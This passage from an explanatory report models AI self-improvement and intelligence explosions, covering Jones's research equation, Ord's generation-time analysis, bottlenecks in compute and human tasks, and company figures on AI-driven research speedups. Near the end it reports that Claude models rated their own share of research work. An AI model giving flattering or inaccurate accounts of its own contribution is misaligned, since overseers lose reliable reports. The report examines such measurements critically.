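- If *p* is above 1, the growth rate rises with *A*. Each doubling takes less time than the one before, and the doubling times shrink so fast that they add up to a finite total. *A* reaches infinity at a definite date, which is singular growth.

When the exponent *p* is above 1 with human labour and computing power held constant, progress accelerates in a self-sustaining way. Cunningham and colleagues caution that *p* may not stay above 1, so the acceleration could be temporary.

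### Where the exponent comes from

The equation behind this model comes from the economist Charles Jones. Earlier models of economic growth implied that a country with more researchers would grow at a permanently higher rate. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, found that the records of industrialised countries contradicted this and proposed a modified model. Its central equation is:

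dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1 − β)

*L* is the amount of research labour and δ is the productivity of a single researcher. The other parameters, λ and β, describe two ways in which research falls short of expectations.

The exponent λ accounts for duplicated effort, and Jones's model caps it at 1. Researchers working at the same time sometimes try the same thing, and large groups need coordination, so doubling the number of researchers less than doubles progress. With λ = 0.5, a laboratory has to quadruple its staff to double its speed. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, had already given a reason to doubt the cap for machines. He thought that multiplying a machine's capacity by *n* would multiply its scientific output by much more than *n*, because the parts of one machine can share everything they know, while human scientists have to talk to each other. In Jones's notation,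 λ would then be above 1. Solomonoff offered no measurements, and his argument fits one large machine better than thousands of separate copies of an AI system.

The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The higher it is, the more each advance slows the next. Tadepalli (2026) gives two examples from AI in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. Researchers have already removed duplicated text from web training data and corrected the balance between model size and the amount of training data, and neither gain can be repeated.

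With a constant number of human researchers, *p* is 1 − β, which is below 1 whenever ideas get harder to find, so growth slows. In Jones's account, technology has kept growing exponentially only because the number of researchers has grown too.

AI changes this because algorithmic efficiency could itself supply researchers. Suppose that AI systems can do all the work of AI research, and that *C* is the computing power available to run them. If *A* doubles, the same chips can run twice as many artificial researchers, so L = C·A. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives:

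dA/dt = δ·(C·A)^λ·A^(1 − β) = (δ·C^λ)·A^(1 + λ − β)

This is the simple model again, with k = δ·C^λ and p = 1 + λ − β. The labour that efficiency creates adds λ to the exponent, and the growing difficulty of research subtracts β. Growth is singular if λ > β.

The step L = C·A requires full automation. It also requires *A* to measure how efficiently AI systems run, but Cunningham and colleagues define *A* by the computing power needed to train them. Halving the computing power needed for training does not necessarily double the number of artificial researchers that a given set of chips can run.

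### How much harder ideas get

The best-known measurements of β come from *Are ideas getting harder to find?* by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020). They define research productivity as a technology's growth rate divided by the number of researchers working on it. If productivity stayed constant, a fixed number of researchers could sustain exponential growth. Bloom and colleagues found sharp falls in productivity across industries, products and firms, including the eighteen-fold fall for computer chips that Thorstad cites.

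In the working-paper version, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) also estimate β for each case by comparing the fall in research productivity with the growth of the technology. For chips, research productivity fell by about 7% a year while transistor density grew by about 35% a year, so β is about 7/35, or 0.2. For the US economy as a whole, β is 3.4. Since the 1930s, research productivity in the US economy has fallen 41-fold while research effort has risen 23-fold. Most estimates of β for crop yields lie between 2.5 and 7.2, although on one measure research on cotton became more productive.

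Chips, the standard example of ideas getting harder to find, therefore have the mildest diminishing returns of any technology in the study. Research productivity in chips fell quickly because the industry expanded its research faster than any other and so used up ideas faster. Thorstad's eighteen-fold figure is correct, but it reflects how much research chipmakers did as well as how hard the research was.

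Bloom and colleagues mention that productivity may also have fallen because established firms shifted towards "defensive" research that protects their market position. If so, part of the measured β reflects business strategy and might not apply to AI systems that work only on improving their successors.

### Telling *p* from *r*

Papers on this subject use *r* for two different numbers. Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) uses it for the exponent, which this report calls *p*. Tadepalli uses it for the returns to research, meaning the number of times *A* doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. This report always uses *r* in Tadepalli's sense.

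For Jones's equation, *r* is λ/β. In its solution, A^β rises roughly in proportion to the accumulated total of L^λ. If research effort has been growing steadily and doubles, that total rises by a factor of 2^λ, so *A* rises by a factor of 2^(λ/β), which is λ/β doublings.

When AI systems supply the labour, each doubling of *A* doubles the research workforce. If doubling the research effort yields more than one doubling of *A*, each round of progress adds more than enough research effort to produce the next, and growth accelerates. The same condition follows from p − 1 = λ − β = β(r − 1), since with β positive, *p* is above 1 exactly when *r* is above 1.

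The two numbers differ in size, however, and *r* is easier to measure. The ratio of the past growth rates of technology and research effort gives *r*, but it does not separate λ from β. Bloom and colleagues' β of 0.2 for chips assumes no duplicated effort (λ = 1), so *r* is 5 and *p* is 1.8. If λ is 0.5 instead, the same data imply a β of 0.1, so *r* is still 5 but *p* is only 1.4.

An *r* of 5 is far above the threshold. If machines could do all chip research and denser chips supplied proportionally more of those machines, Moore's law would speed up greatly. But this calculation counts only researchers, and chip progress has also needed increasingly expensive factories. For the US economy as a whole, the same calculation gives an *r* of about 0.3, so acceleration would require some further feedback besides automated research. Estimates for AI software are much closer to 1, with wide margins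 of error.

### Three nearly identical starts

Suppose *k* is 1 per year, *A* starts at 1, and λ is 0.5. The table shows the results for three values of β.

| β | r | p | A after 1 year | After 5 years | After 9 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.25 | 1.1 | 2.87 | 1,024 | 10 billion | infinite |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 2.72 | 148 | 8,103 | 22,026 |
| 0.6 | 0.83 | 0.9 | 2.59 | 58 | 613 | 1,024 |

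The formulas are (1 − t/10)^(−10) for the top row, e^t for the middle one and (1 + t/10)^10 for the bottom one. With β = 0.4, *A* rises 1,024-fold in the first five years and another 1,024-fold in the next two and a half, and each further 1,024-fold rise takes half as long as the one before. Doubling the computing power would multiply *k* by 2^0.5, or about 1.41, and *A* would become infinite in about year 7 instead of year 10.

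After one year the highest and lowest values differ by only about 11%, which would be hard to detect with existing rough measures of AI progress. Ord argues more generally that near the borderline, small differences in the parameters lead to completely different futures, and that the measurements are too noisy to show which one is coming.

He also doubts that anyone working on these models expects *A* to become infinite. An exponential curve can describe the early growth of a population well, even though crowding later flattens it into an S-curve, and a curve with a singularity can likewise be useful over part of its range. Solomonoff thought that infinities in scientific equations usually mark the point where the equations stop being valid.

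*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines the technological feedback loop with an economic one, in which higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation, automating software research fully and other sectors by only 5% produces a singularity within six years. Here too, it is safer to read the six years as the period in which the model would have to break down than as a forecast of when anything becomes infinite.

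### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

In the model dA/dt = k·A^p, growth that is faster than exponential always ends in a singularity. Ord shows that under other formulas, growth can be faster than exponential without ending in one. To test a formula, one can add up the time that *A* needs for each successive small gain. *A* reaches infinity at a definite date if the total is finite, and never does if the total grows without limit.

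His main example is dA/dt = A·log A. The logarithm of *A* then grows exponentially, so *A* grows doubly exponentially but remains finite at every date. If *A* starts at 2 and *t* is in years, *A* is about 6.6 after one year, 1.1 million after three years, and a 45-digit number after five years.

If *A* grows at a rate proportional to A·log A, its growth is doubly exponential, the pattern Kurzweil believes computing has followed. In a 2003 exchange with Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec, he argued that this formula is more plausible than a power of *A* above 1, because he could not see how a finite world would produce infinite knowledge. Both he and Ord justify the formula by treating *A* as the number of researchers and assuming that each becomes slightly more productive as the community grows, in proportion to the logarithm of its size.

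The assumption is reasonable but fragile. Duplicated effort or harder ideas would easily push growth below this narrow band, and slightly stronger benefits of scale would push it into a singularity. Growth of this kind would be little more than a curiosity if progress were smooth and continuous. Ord's more important result comes from dropping the assumption that progress is smooth.

### Why the length of a round decides the matter

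An AI system has to finish part of its work on a successor before the successor can help. Developers may need months to train a model or years to introduce a better way of making chips. Ord therefore models self-improvement as a series of rounds and calls the length of each round the generation time.

1. Each round raises *A* by a finite amount, perhaps an enormous one.
2. Any finite number of rounds therefore leaves *A* finite, so *A* can become infinite by some date only if infinitely many rounds fit in before it.
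3. For that, the generation times must shrink towards zero fast enough to add up to a finite total. Ord names this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes divide a finite journey into infinitely many steps.
4. The gains must also add up to more than any finite limit. They may shrink from round to round, provided that they don't shrink too quickly.

By Ord's Singularity Theorem, growth is singular if and only if the conditions in steps 3 and 4 both hold.

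Rounds can become arbitrarily short without meeting the Zeno condition. If the *n*th round lasts 1/*n* years, the total length of the rounds grows without limit. The first million rounds take about 14 years, and only finitely many rounds are finished by any date, so there is no singularity even if each round multiplies *A* by 2^*A*. If the *n*th round instead lasts 1/*n*^1.01 years, all the rounds together take about 101 years, and *A* becomes infinite at that point even if the *n*th round adds only 1/*n* to it. A small change in how fast the rounds shorten matters more here than a very large change in how much each round adds to *A*.

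In the example with β = 0.4, suppose the AI systems improve in rounds of exactly three months, and in each round *A* rises at the pace set by its level when the round began. After five years *A* is about 265 instead of 1,024. At year 10, when the smooth equation reaches infinity, *A* is about 9 million. It continues to accelerate after that but never becomes infinite.

Singular growth is still possible if the rounds get shorter. Ord illustrates this with a toy version of Solomonoff's model, the same speed explosion that Chalmers describes. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, the next six months and so on, so infinitely many doublings are complete by year 4.

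Solomonoff's own calculation was less abrupt. He assumed that the cost of computing halves every four years, that this shortens to two years once artificial scientists match the human computer science community in capacity, and that investors keep buying more of them as prices fall. If a year's spending initially buys as much capacity as the whole human community has, capacity in his equations becomes infinite after about 4.6 years. With a tenth of the money this takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21.5, so cutting funding a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long. He did not take the infinity literally, but he thought scientific capacity was very likely to increase a hundredfold within those 11 years.

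Moravec later found that the doublings need not continue. According to Ord, he showed that the *n*th generation of machines need only be faster than the first by a factor that grows with the square of *n*. A speed-up in simple proportion to *n* is not enough, because the rounds then shorten as 1/*n* and their total time grows without limit.

But in practice, rounds almost certainly have a minimum length. The next table adds one to the toy model, with *A* starting at 1 and doubling each round.

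| Shortest possible round | A at year 4 | A at year 5 | A at year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | infinite | – | – |
| One month | 64 | 262,144 | about 1.07 billion |
| Three months | 32 | 512 | 8,192 |
| Six months | 16 | 64 | 256 |

Without any self-improvement, *A* would be 8 at year 6. Any minimum length removes the singularity, and growth eventually becomes an ordinary exponential at the fastest pace the minimum allows. A one-month minimum leaves *A* about four million times higher at year 6 than a six-month minimum does.

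Ord considers it highly unlikely that generation times can approach zero. An AI system may take only seconds to rewrite the software tools around itself, but these tools are a tiny part of what makes AI systems good at research, so he expects the gains from that loop to run out quickly if nothing else improves. Better ways of training a model take months, and replacing the most advanced technique for printing chips could take decades.

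He therefore finds it plausible that an explosion would go through several phases. Progress is exponential while humans do the research. As AI systems take over, the rounds get shorter and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, growth is exponential again at a much higher rate, until *A* approaches some ceiling and levels off. The models that end in a singularity would describe only the phase when the rounds are getting shorter.

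This makes it hard to recognise singular growth from outside. If monthly growth rose from 10% to 20% to 30% and kept rising by ten points a month, *A* would grow about 310-fold in a year but still be finite at every date. Doubling times can also mislead, because they can shrink towards zero while the rounds stay the same length, as long as each round achieves more than the last. Ord concludes that no measurement over a limited period can confirm or rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about the formula. He suggests governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times.

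Generation time also depends on how people take part. If every round includes a step that only a person carries out, such as reviewing a design or approving a training run, no round can be shorter than that step. This would be enough to prevent singular growth, but progress might still be unmanageable, since a review that takes a day allows hundreds of rounds a year. Ord also warns that self-improvement could be dangerous without changing the shape of the curve. If it only made progress ten times faster, society would have to absorb a decade of advances every year.

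### Efficiency and intelligence

In every version of Jones's equation described here, *A* measures efficiency. When *A* doubles, twice as many artificial researchers can run on the same chips, but none of them is more intelligent. Ord therefore calls the process an "efficiency explosion", or more precisely a "labour explosion". He regards the model as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent and would presumably do so whenever that was more effective.

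Tadepalli doubts that more copies can always make up for less ability. Jones's equation adds up research labour as if it were all of one kind, which implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible. In his own model, AI progress raises both the efficiency of AI systems and their capability, meaning the share of research tasks they can do at all.

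Until AI systems can do every task, self-sustaining acceleration requires both their efficiency and their capability to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, a growing artificial workforce is held up by the tasks that only people can do. If only capability improves, the same computing power has to cover more tasks, and each task gets less of it. This weakens Ord's claim about a lower bound, which holds only if AI systems can already do the whole job. A model that starts from full automation can't show whether efficiency gains would lead to it.

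Measuring intelligence raises the problem of scale that troubled Chalmers and Thorstad. Ord's mathematics solves part of it. If a quantity becomes infinite at a certain date, so does its logarithm, so switching between the two scales does not change whether growth is singular. It can change whether growth is faster than exponential, because a quantity can grow faster than exponentially while its logarithm does not.

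The choice of measure still matters when one scale has a maximum and the other doesn't. If an AI system stops making mistakes, the average time it works before making one becomes infinite, but its score on the same tasks only reaches 100%. Ord points out that the time horizon, a popular measure based on the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, behaves somewhat like this. A system with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of task in the test, but it might still lack creativity or the ability to learn from a few examples.

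Unlimited efficiency might leave similar gaps in what AI systems can do. Much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning, in which a system practises a task and receives a reward when its answer passes an automatic check. Where no such check exists, more computing power may not help much, and Ord thinks performance could level off. So even if *A* became infinite, AI systems might not surpass people at work that nobody knows how to score automatically.

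## Limits from compute, human labour and physics

The rule that AI progress accelerates when the returns to research (*r*) are above 1 assumes that research effort doubles whenever the number of artificial researchers doubles. But AI research also needs chips for experiments, data for training and, at least for now, people. If artificial researchers become abundant while one of these inputs stays scarce, that input becomes a bottleneck, and a severe enough bottleneck stops the acceleration however high *r* is.

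### Compute for experiments

AI researchers test many of their ideas by training models, which takes a lot of computing power. A laboratory with a million artificial researchers and no new chips might be unable to run more experiments than before. But its researchers could design each experiment more carefully, discard bad ideas earlier and test more ideas on small models.

Economists describe this trade-off with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing power, a laboratory that minimises its costs will use σ% more computing power per researcher. When σ is above 1, labour and computing power are substitutes, and enough of one can make up for a shortage of the other. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarce input sets a ceiling. With computing power *K*, labour *L* and equal weights, the standard formula for research effort *F*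 is:

F = (½·K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½·L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

The table shows how many times research effort multiplies when labour grows and computing power does not.

| σ | Labour × 10 | Labour × 1,000 | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | unlimited |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 330 | unlimited |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, put this formula into Jones's equation to work out when algorithmic efficiency would explode on a fixed stock of chips. If σ is above 1, *r* only has to be above 1. If σ is exactly 1, the threshold is higher, and with equal weights *r* has to be above 2. If σ is below 1, no value of *r* is high enough as long as ideas get harder to find. An explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find, in which case human researchers could set one off without AI. Whitfill and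 Wu find that fairly implausible.

They estimated σ from how laboratories had responded to prices, using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Staff numbers came from a commercial database, wages from financial statements and job listings, and the price of computing power from the cost of renting chips. Two versions of the model gave opposite answers:

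- If the input is computing power as such, σ is 2.58, so labour can easily replace it.
- If the input is the number of experiments a laboratory can afford near the scale of its largest models, σ is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would make labour and experiments almost perfect complements.

The estimates conflict because computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, while the largest models grew so fast that an experiment at their scale became more expensive relative to wages. Meanwhile, laboratories spent a growing share of their budgets on computing power. They may have been switching to the cheaper input or paying more for one they could not replace.

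The data aren't good enough to show which it was. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they took a press report that OpenAI's research compute was a third of its training compute in 2024 and applied that ratio to every laboratory and year. This assumes that the number of large experiments stayed constant, so they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for OpenAI in 2024, in which 90% of research and development compute went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. A constant error in the ratio would not affect σ, but a change in the ratio over time would. The first estimate uses better data, but adding training compute to the regression changed it, which should not have happened.

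Whitfill and Wu are also co-authors of the Cunningham paper, which calls their findings inconclusive. It proposes that laboratories give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute. This would be expensive. Varying the amount of AI labour would cost less, and the cheapest option is to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both. Even if large experiments are essential today, AI systems might loosen the constraint by becoming better than people at predicting from small experiments how large models will behave. Whitfill and Wu hold this skill constant.

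Training runs may create a separate bottleneck. Tadepalli reports that Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained old model designs with and without particular innovations and accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Innovations that help more at larger scale contributed a factor of 2,700, leaving only about 2.6-fold that does not depend on scale. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with C = min(A, T)·T, where *C* is capability, *A* is the level of algorithmic progress and *T* is training compute. If *T* stays at 100 while *A* rises from 1 to 100, capability rises a hundredfold, but any further rise in *A* adds nothing. However, they point out that researchers may have found scale-dependent innovations because they were scaling up compute, and might otherwise have found different ones.

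### Tasks that stay with people

Suppose a research project takes a person ten months, and AI systems can do nine months of that work. If they work ten times as fast as the person, the project takes 1.9 months, which is 5.3 times faster. At a hundred times the person's speed, it takes 1.09 months, which is 9.2 times faster. However fast the AI systems get, the person's month of work remains, so the project can't become more than ten times faster. The same limit applies to any process in which a tenth of the work can't be sped up.

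One of the two assumptions behind the tenfold limit is that no amount of automated work can make up for missing human work. Tadepalli's model relaxes this by letting tasks partly substitute for each other, with σ now measuring how easily they do so. If people do a share *h* of research tasks and all researchers move to those tasks, unlimited artificial labour can speed up research by at most (1/h)^(1/(1−σ)).

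| Share of tasks left to people | σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 100 | about 370 |
| 5% | 20 | 400 | about 2,200 |
| 1% | 100 | 10,000 | about 130,000 |

Tadepalli uses a σ of 0.61, from an economic model of automation by the research group Epoch AI, and considers values from 0 to 0.83. The ceilings are high at 0.61. If people still did a tenth of the tasks and the artificial workforce were a hundred times the size of the human one, research would go about 68 times faster.

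The other assumption is that the human share stays at a tenth, but Tadepalli's model lets it shrink. His requirement that efficiency and capability both improve fast enough then means that each doubling of cumulative research effort must at least double both efficiency and the ceiling set by human tasks. The ceiling can rise that fast only if AI systems take over the remaining tasks quickly enough.

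To estimate how quickly that happens, Tadepalli uses the time horizon, which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures as the length of task that a system completes half the time. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to better software. He combines this growth rate with the range of task lengths in METR's tests, in which each doubling of the horizon would automate about 60% of the remaining human work. From these figures, he estimates that each doubling of research effort doubles the ceiling 3.45 times and efficiency 1.07 times. The 95% intervals are wide, at 0.60 to 8.22 for the ceiling and 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency. Both conditions hold in 49% of his simulated draws, and efficiency is the weaker of the two in 80%.

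This suggests that the remaining tenth of the work would be a temporary obstacle. Even with σ at 0, Tadepalli's central figures imply that the ceiling doubles about 1.35 times per doubling of research effort, still above the threshold. The tenfold objection would then be decisive only if AI systems never learn some tasks. However, Tadepalli assumes that the length of a task determines whether an AI system can do it, which is doubtful for research. AI systems may learn to do a week of programming before they learn to make a five-minute decision to abandon a project.

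He warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion. His model also leaves out experimental compute, so it cannot show whether the bottleneck that Whitfill and Wu tried to measure would prevent one.

### Growth spurts

AI systems will probably be better at improving some parts of AI development than others. Cunningham and colleagues show how this could produce a burst of progress followed by a stall. Suppose that training a model requires two processes whose computing costs add up, so that overall efficiency *A* depends on the efficiency of each:

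1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

AI systems can improve A₂, the efficiency of the second process, but not A₁, the efficiency of the first. Suppose the first process uses 1 unit of compute and the second uses 10, for a total of 11. If A₂ doubles in each round, the total falls to 6, then 3.5, 2.25, 1.63, 1.31 and 1.16. Overall efficiency rises by 83% in the first round and 71% in the second, but by only 14% in the sixth. It can never exceed 11 times its starting level, because the first process still uses 1 unit.

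If better AI systems also shortened the rounds, progress could speed up for a while before it stalled, and at first it would look much like the start of an intelligence explosion. Telling the two apart would require knowing which processes were improving and how much of the total cost they still made up. Progress would pick up again if AI systems became able to improve A₁.

A process may also be close to its natural limit. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a kernel, a low-level routine that runs on a chip. If it operates at 50% efficiency, it can at most double its efficiency. They expect AI systems to help most where checking results takes few resources, such as in making models cheaper to run, and least where it takes many, such as in designing new model architectures. They also cite a model by Cunningham and Manish Shetty that compares AI research to picking apples, in which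 AI systems can reach only up to a certain height. Once they have picked the apples within reach, further picking has to wait for a more capable system.

### Data, chips, energy and physical ceilings

Data could limit AI progress even if researchers and chips were plentiful. Beren Millidge, whom Cunningham and colleagues cite, argues that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. Gains from filtering a model's initial training text probably can't be repeated, but the data for later training may be easier to expand, since AI systems could help design practice tasks. Ho and colleagues hold that most algorithmic progress has let models learn more from the same data. If so, data would not become a bottleneck.

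The more compute the loop needs, the more chips and energy limit it. If artificial researchers can substitute for experiments, the existing chips may be enough. If they can't, progress depends on growth in hardware. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI computing power grows 3.3-fold a year. Five more years at that rate would multiply it nearly 400 times. Electricity, factories and investment would have to keep up, though better chips would reduce the amount needed. In the United States, local opposition led companies to cancel at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and cancelled projects over three years were worth $85 billion.

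Chip manufacture depends on a long chain of specialised suppliers. In a February 2026 talk, Jones cited the Dutch company ASML's chip-making machines as an example of a single link on which a whole industry depends. Better AI could help design such machines, but people or robots would still have to build them and install them in factories. This is one reason Ord expects this kind of progress to take much longer than progress in software.

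As Thorstad argues, physics ultimately limits how far chips can improve. Any given computation also needs some minimum number of steps. How much these limits matter depends on how far away they are, which nobody knows. If algorithms could become a thousand times more efficient than today's, the loop could go through about ten doublings before reaching the limit, which would be little comfort to people living through them.

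### Narrow and broad capabilities

Even if nothing stops the loop, it might accelerate AI research and little else. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities that help AI systems improve algorithms from the broad capabilities that raise economic output. Only the narrow ones feed back into AI research. The loop would help chemistry, nursing and management only if better algorithms also made AI systems better at that work.

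Whether broad capability accelerates along with AI research depends on how strongly efficiency gains translate into broad capability. Suppose the exponent *p* in the simple model of self-improvement is 1.1, so that AI research accelerates, but the effect of a given percentage gain in efficiency on broad capability weakens by 0.2% each time efficiency rises by 1%. The relevant total is then 1.1 − 0.2 = 0.9. Because this is below 1, growth in broad capability slows while growth in algorithmic efficiency speeds up.

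AI research could accelerate without the wider economy doing so if AI systems run short of data for practical work but not for programming, where a computer can check the answer. Cunningham and colleagues describe a scenario with rapid progress in software, mathematics and perhaps computational chemistry, and slow progress in messier fields. But this gap might not last. A system good only at improving algorithms could discover one that learns new tasks from very few examples, and its successors might become good at almost anything. A slow economy therefore would not prove that AI research was not accelerating, and accelerating benchmark scores would not prove that the economy would soon follow.

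### Weak links in the wider economy

Broad capabilities may also affect the economy less than expected. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, calls the tasks that hold back everything else "weak links". Computers today have 100 million times as many transistors as those of the 1970s, but their users are not 100 million times more productive, since people still have to decide what to compute. The idea comes partly from the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after its rubber O-rings leaked. The disaster helped inspire Michael Kremer's 1993 "O-ring" model of economic development, in which the weakest part of a process limits the whole (Conversable Economist, *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least*, 2026).

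*Past Automation and Future A.I*, a preliminary paper by Jones and Tonetti (2026), calculates how much the economy would gain if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks. If those tasks account for a share *s* of GDP, output is multiplied by (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ)), where σ again measures how easily tasks substitute for each other. Software is about 2% of US GDP, so at σ = 0.5, infinitely productive software would raise output by only about 2%. If AI took over cognitive work worth a third of GDP, output would rise by 18% at σ = 0.3 and 50% at σ = 0.5, and would more than triple at σ = 0.75.

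The gain therefore depends heavily on σ. According to Conversable Economist, Jones's published article gives a gain of 19% when AI replaces cognitive labour that makes up half of all inputs. That figure implies a σ of about 0.2, and at σ = 0.5 output would double. The calculation also holds everything else fixed, so the displaced workers add no output elsewhere. If they could all do the remaining tasks as well as the people already doing them, the gain at the lower σ would be nearly 80%.

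Jones and Tonetti also simulate growth in which automation produces new ideas that lead to more automation. If AI continues the historical pattern of US business, annual growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If the whole economy improves as fast as the computer industry has, and AI eventually automates every task, income becomes infinite around 2060. If 5% of tasks always need people, output stays finite, and growth eventually slows to the rate at which people get better at those tasks.

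The estimates behind these simulations are very sensitive to the automation data used. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks industries had automated in each year, and they call this measurement "heroic". Halving the automation rates ChatGPT gave for private business lowers their minimum estimate of how much faster machines improve than people from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

Some critics think the simulations are much too slow. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects automation to happen earlier and so predicts annual growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces most of the disagreement between economists and the AI industry to how seriously each side takes weak links. Even people who agree that weak links exist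 can disagree by decades about when AI will remove the last ones. Past technologies provide limited evidence about this timing because none of them threatened to automate every task.

### Where human work stays valuable

A bottleneck is scarce by definition, and scarce inputs earn high returns. Jones uses this to explain why there are more radiologists today, and why they earn more, even though the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training them. Radiologists do much more than read scans, so software that reads scans makes the rest of their work more valuable. Jones suggests that automating 75% of a job's tasks can raise pay, whereas automating all of them lowers it, as he expects for Uber drivers.

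Jones and Tonetti's simulations show the same contrast across the whole economy. If some tasks always need people, the share of income going to the owners of machines eventually falls to zero, and workers earn everything. If AI automates every task, the owners' share rises to 100%.

Human work would lose this value if AI systems learned the remaining tasks, or became good enough at everything else to make those tasks unnecessary. It would also lose value in AI research if compute for experiments were the scarce input, because the returns would then go to chip owners. People might have to change roles often even while they remained the bottleneck. On Tadepalli's figures, AI systems take over about 60% of the remaining human research work every 131 days, so a research skill that was essential in January could be automated by summer.

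## How much AI speeds up AI research today

If AI systems are taking over research tasks as fast as Tadepalli's figures imply, the companies that build them should already see the effect in their own work. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish figures suggesting that they do. But each company measures its own work, chooses which results to publish and sells the systems involved. Outside researchers can rarely repeat the measurements, so they mostly reinterpret the published numbers.

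### How much of the work AI systems do

AI systems wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code that Anthropic approved for use in January 2025, and over 80% by May 2026. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites these company figures as evidence that AI systems are automating AI research. Its 22 authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark.

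The amount of code doesn't show how much of the research AI systems do. Anthropic also estimates the share of its research and development that its AI system Claude "leads", meaning that Claude completes the work with only high-level human supervision. The estimated share rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. In its September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic acknowledged that Claude models made these ratings, so they were rating their own work.

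Even if the 26% figure is accurate, it does not imply a large speedup. If the other 74% of the work continued at its old pace, research overall would be at most 1.35 times as fast. The actual gain could be larger, because people also use Claude for much of the work that it does not lead.

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", a goal it had set the previous autumn. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses the term for a system that can complete clearly specified research tasks under human direction, some of which would take a skilled researcher days. Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps, using tools such as a code editor. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour. Before June, agents had worked fewer hours in total than people.

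A workday in this figure is eight hours, so 3.1 workdays is about 25 hours, or roughly one agent running around the clock for each person at work. As eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, this measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An hour of agent time may be worth much more or much less than an hour of a researcher's. Use also varies widely, with the median researcher using over $600 of computing a day at OpenAI's public prices and the heaviest tenth using more than $7,000.

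OpenAI also estimated the agents' success rates by having another AI system classify the outcomes of tasks that researchers had set, excluding tasks with unclear outcomes. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but people had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. Agents that need this help still fit OpenAI's definition of an intern, which includes human direction. The result fits less well with the summary of Chan's paper in GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, which says OpenAI reported systems "routinely" completing tasks that would take its staff days.

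### Engineering and judgement

*When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's June 2026 account of AI in its own laboratory, distinguishes research from engineering, which includes writing code, setting up infrastructure and overseeing training runs. Most of the measured gains are in engineering. At OpenAI, agents produce far more code than in January, and researchers increasingly use them to monitor experiments and fix technical problems. Several teams that held office hours for colleagues with failing experiments saw attendance fall in 2026, and one stopped its sessions to work on other improvements. Very little of what the agents write is still high-level planning, and people continue to set the research priorities.

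There is less evidence on whether AI systems have good research judgement. Chan and colleagues describe an automated system that generated ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a major conference. They note that workshops can have lower standards than the main conference. Reviewers who see only the finished paper may also miss problems that the original researchers would notice.

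Anthropic has directly tested one part of judgement by comparing the next step Claude proposed at difficult moments in real research sessions with the step the human researcher had chosen. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude did as well as or better than the researcher 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. People are probably most likely to choose badly at difficult moments, so Claude's advantage could be smaller on ordinary decisions.

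Other tests give mixed results. Cunningham and colleagues report that recent models generally beat people on optimisation problems, even when the people have 8 to 40 hours to work, but often fail at complex debugging. OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6 Astra, still fails some research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

### How much faster the work goes

Researcher uplift is the factor by which AI raises a researcher's output. It is larger than the speed-up in a company's overall progress, because progress also depends on computing power, which does not increase when researchers work faster.

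Estimates vary widely. In METR (2026), a survey by the nonprofit that measures time horizons, technical workers thought AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Anthropic's staff gave a median estimate of about 4 times in March 2026. Both figures are self-reported, and developers in an earlier METR trial believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

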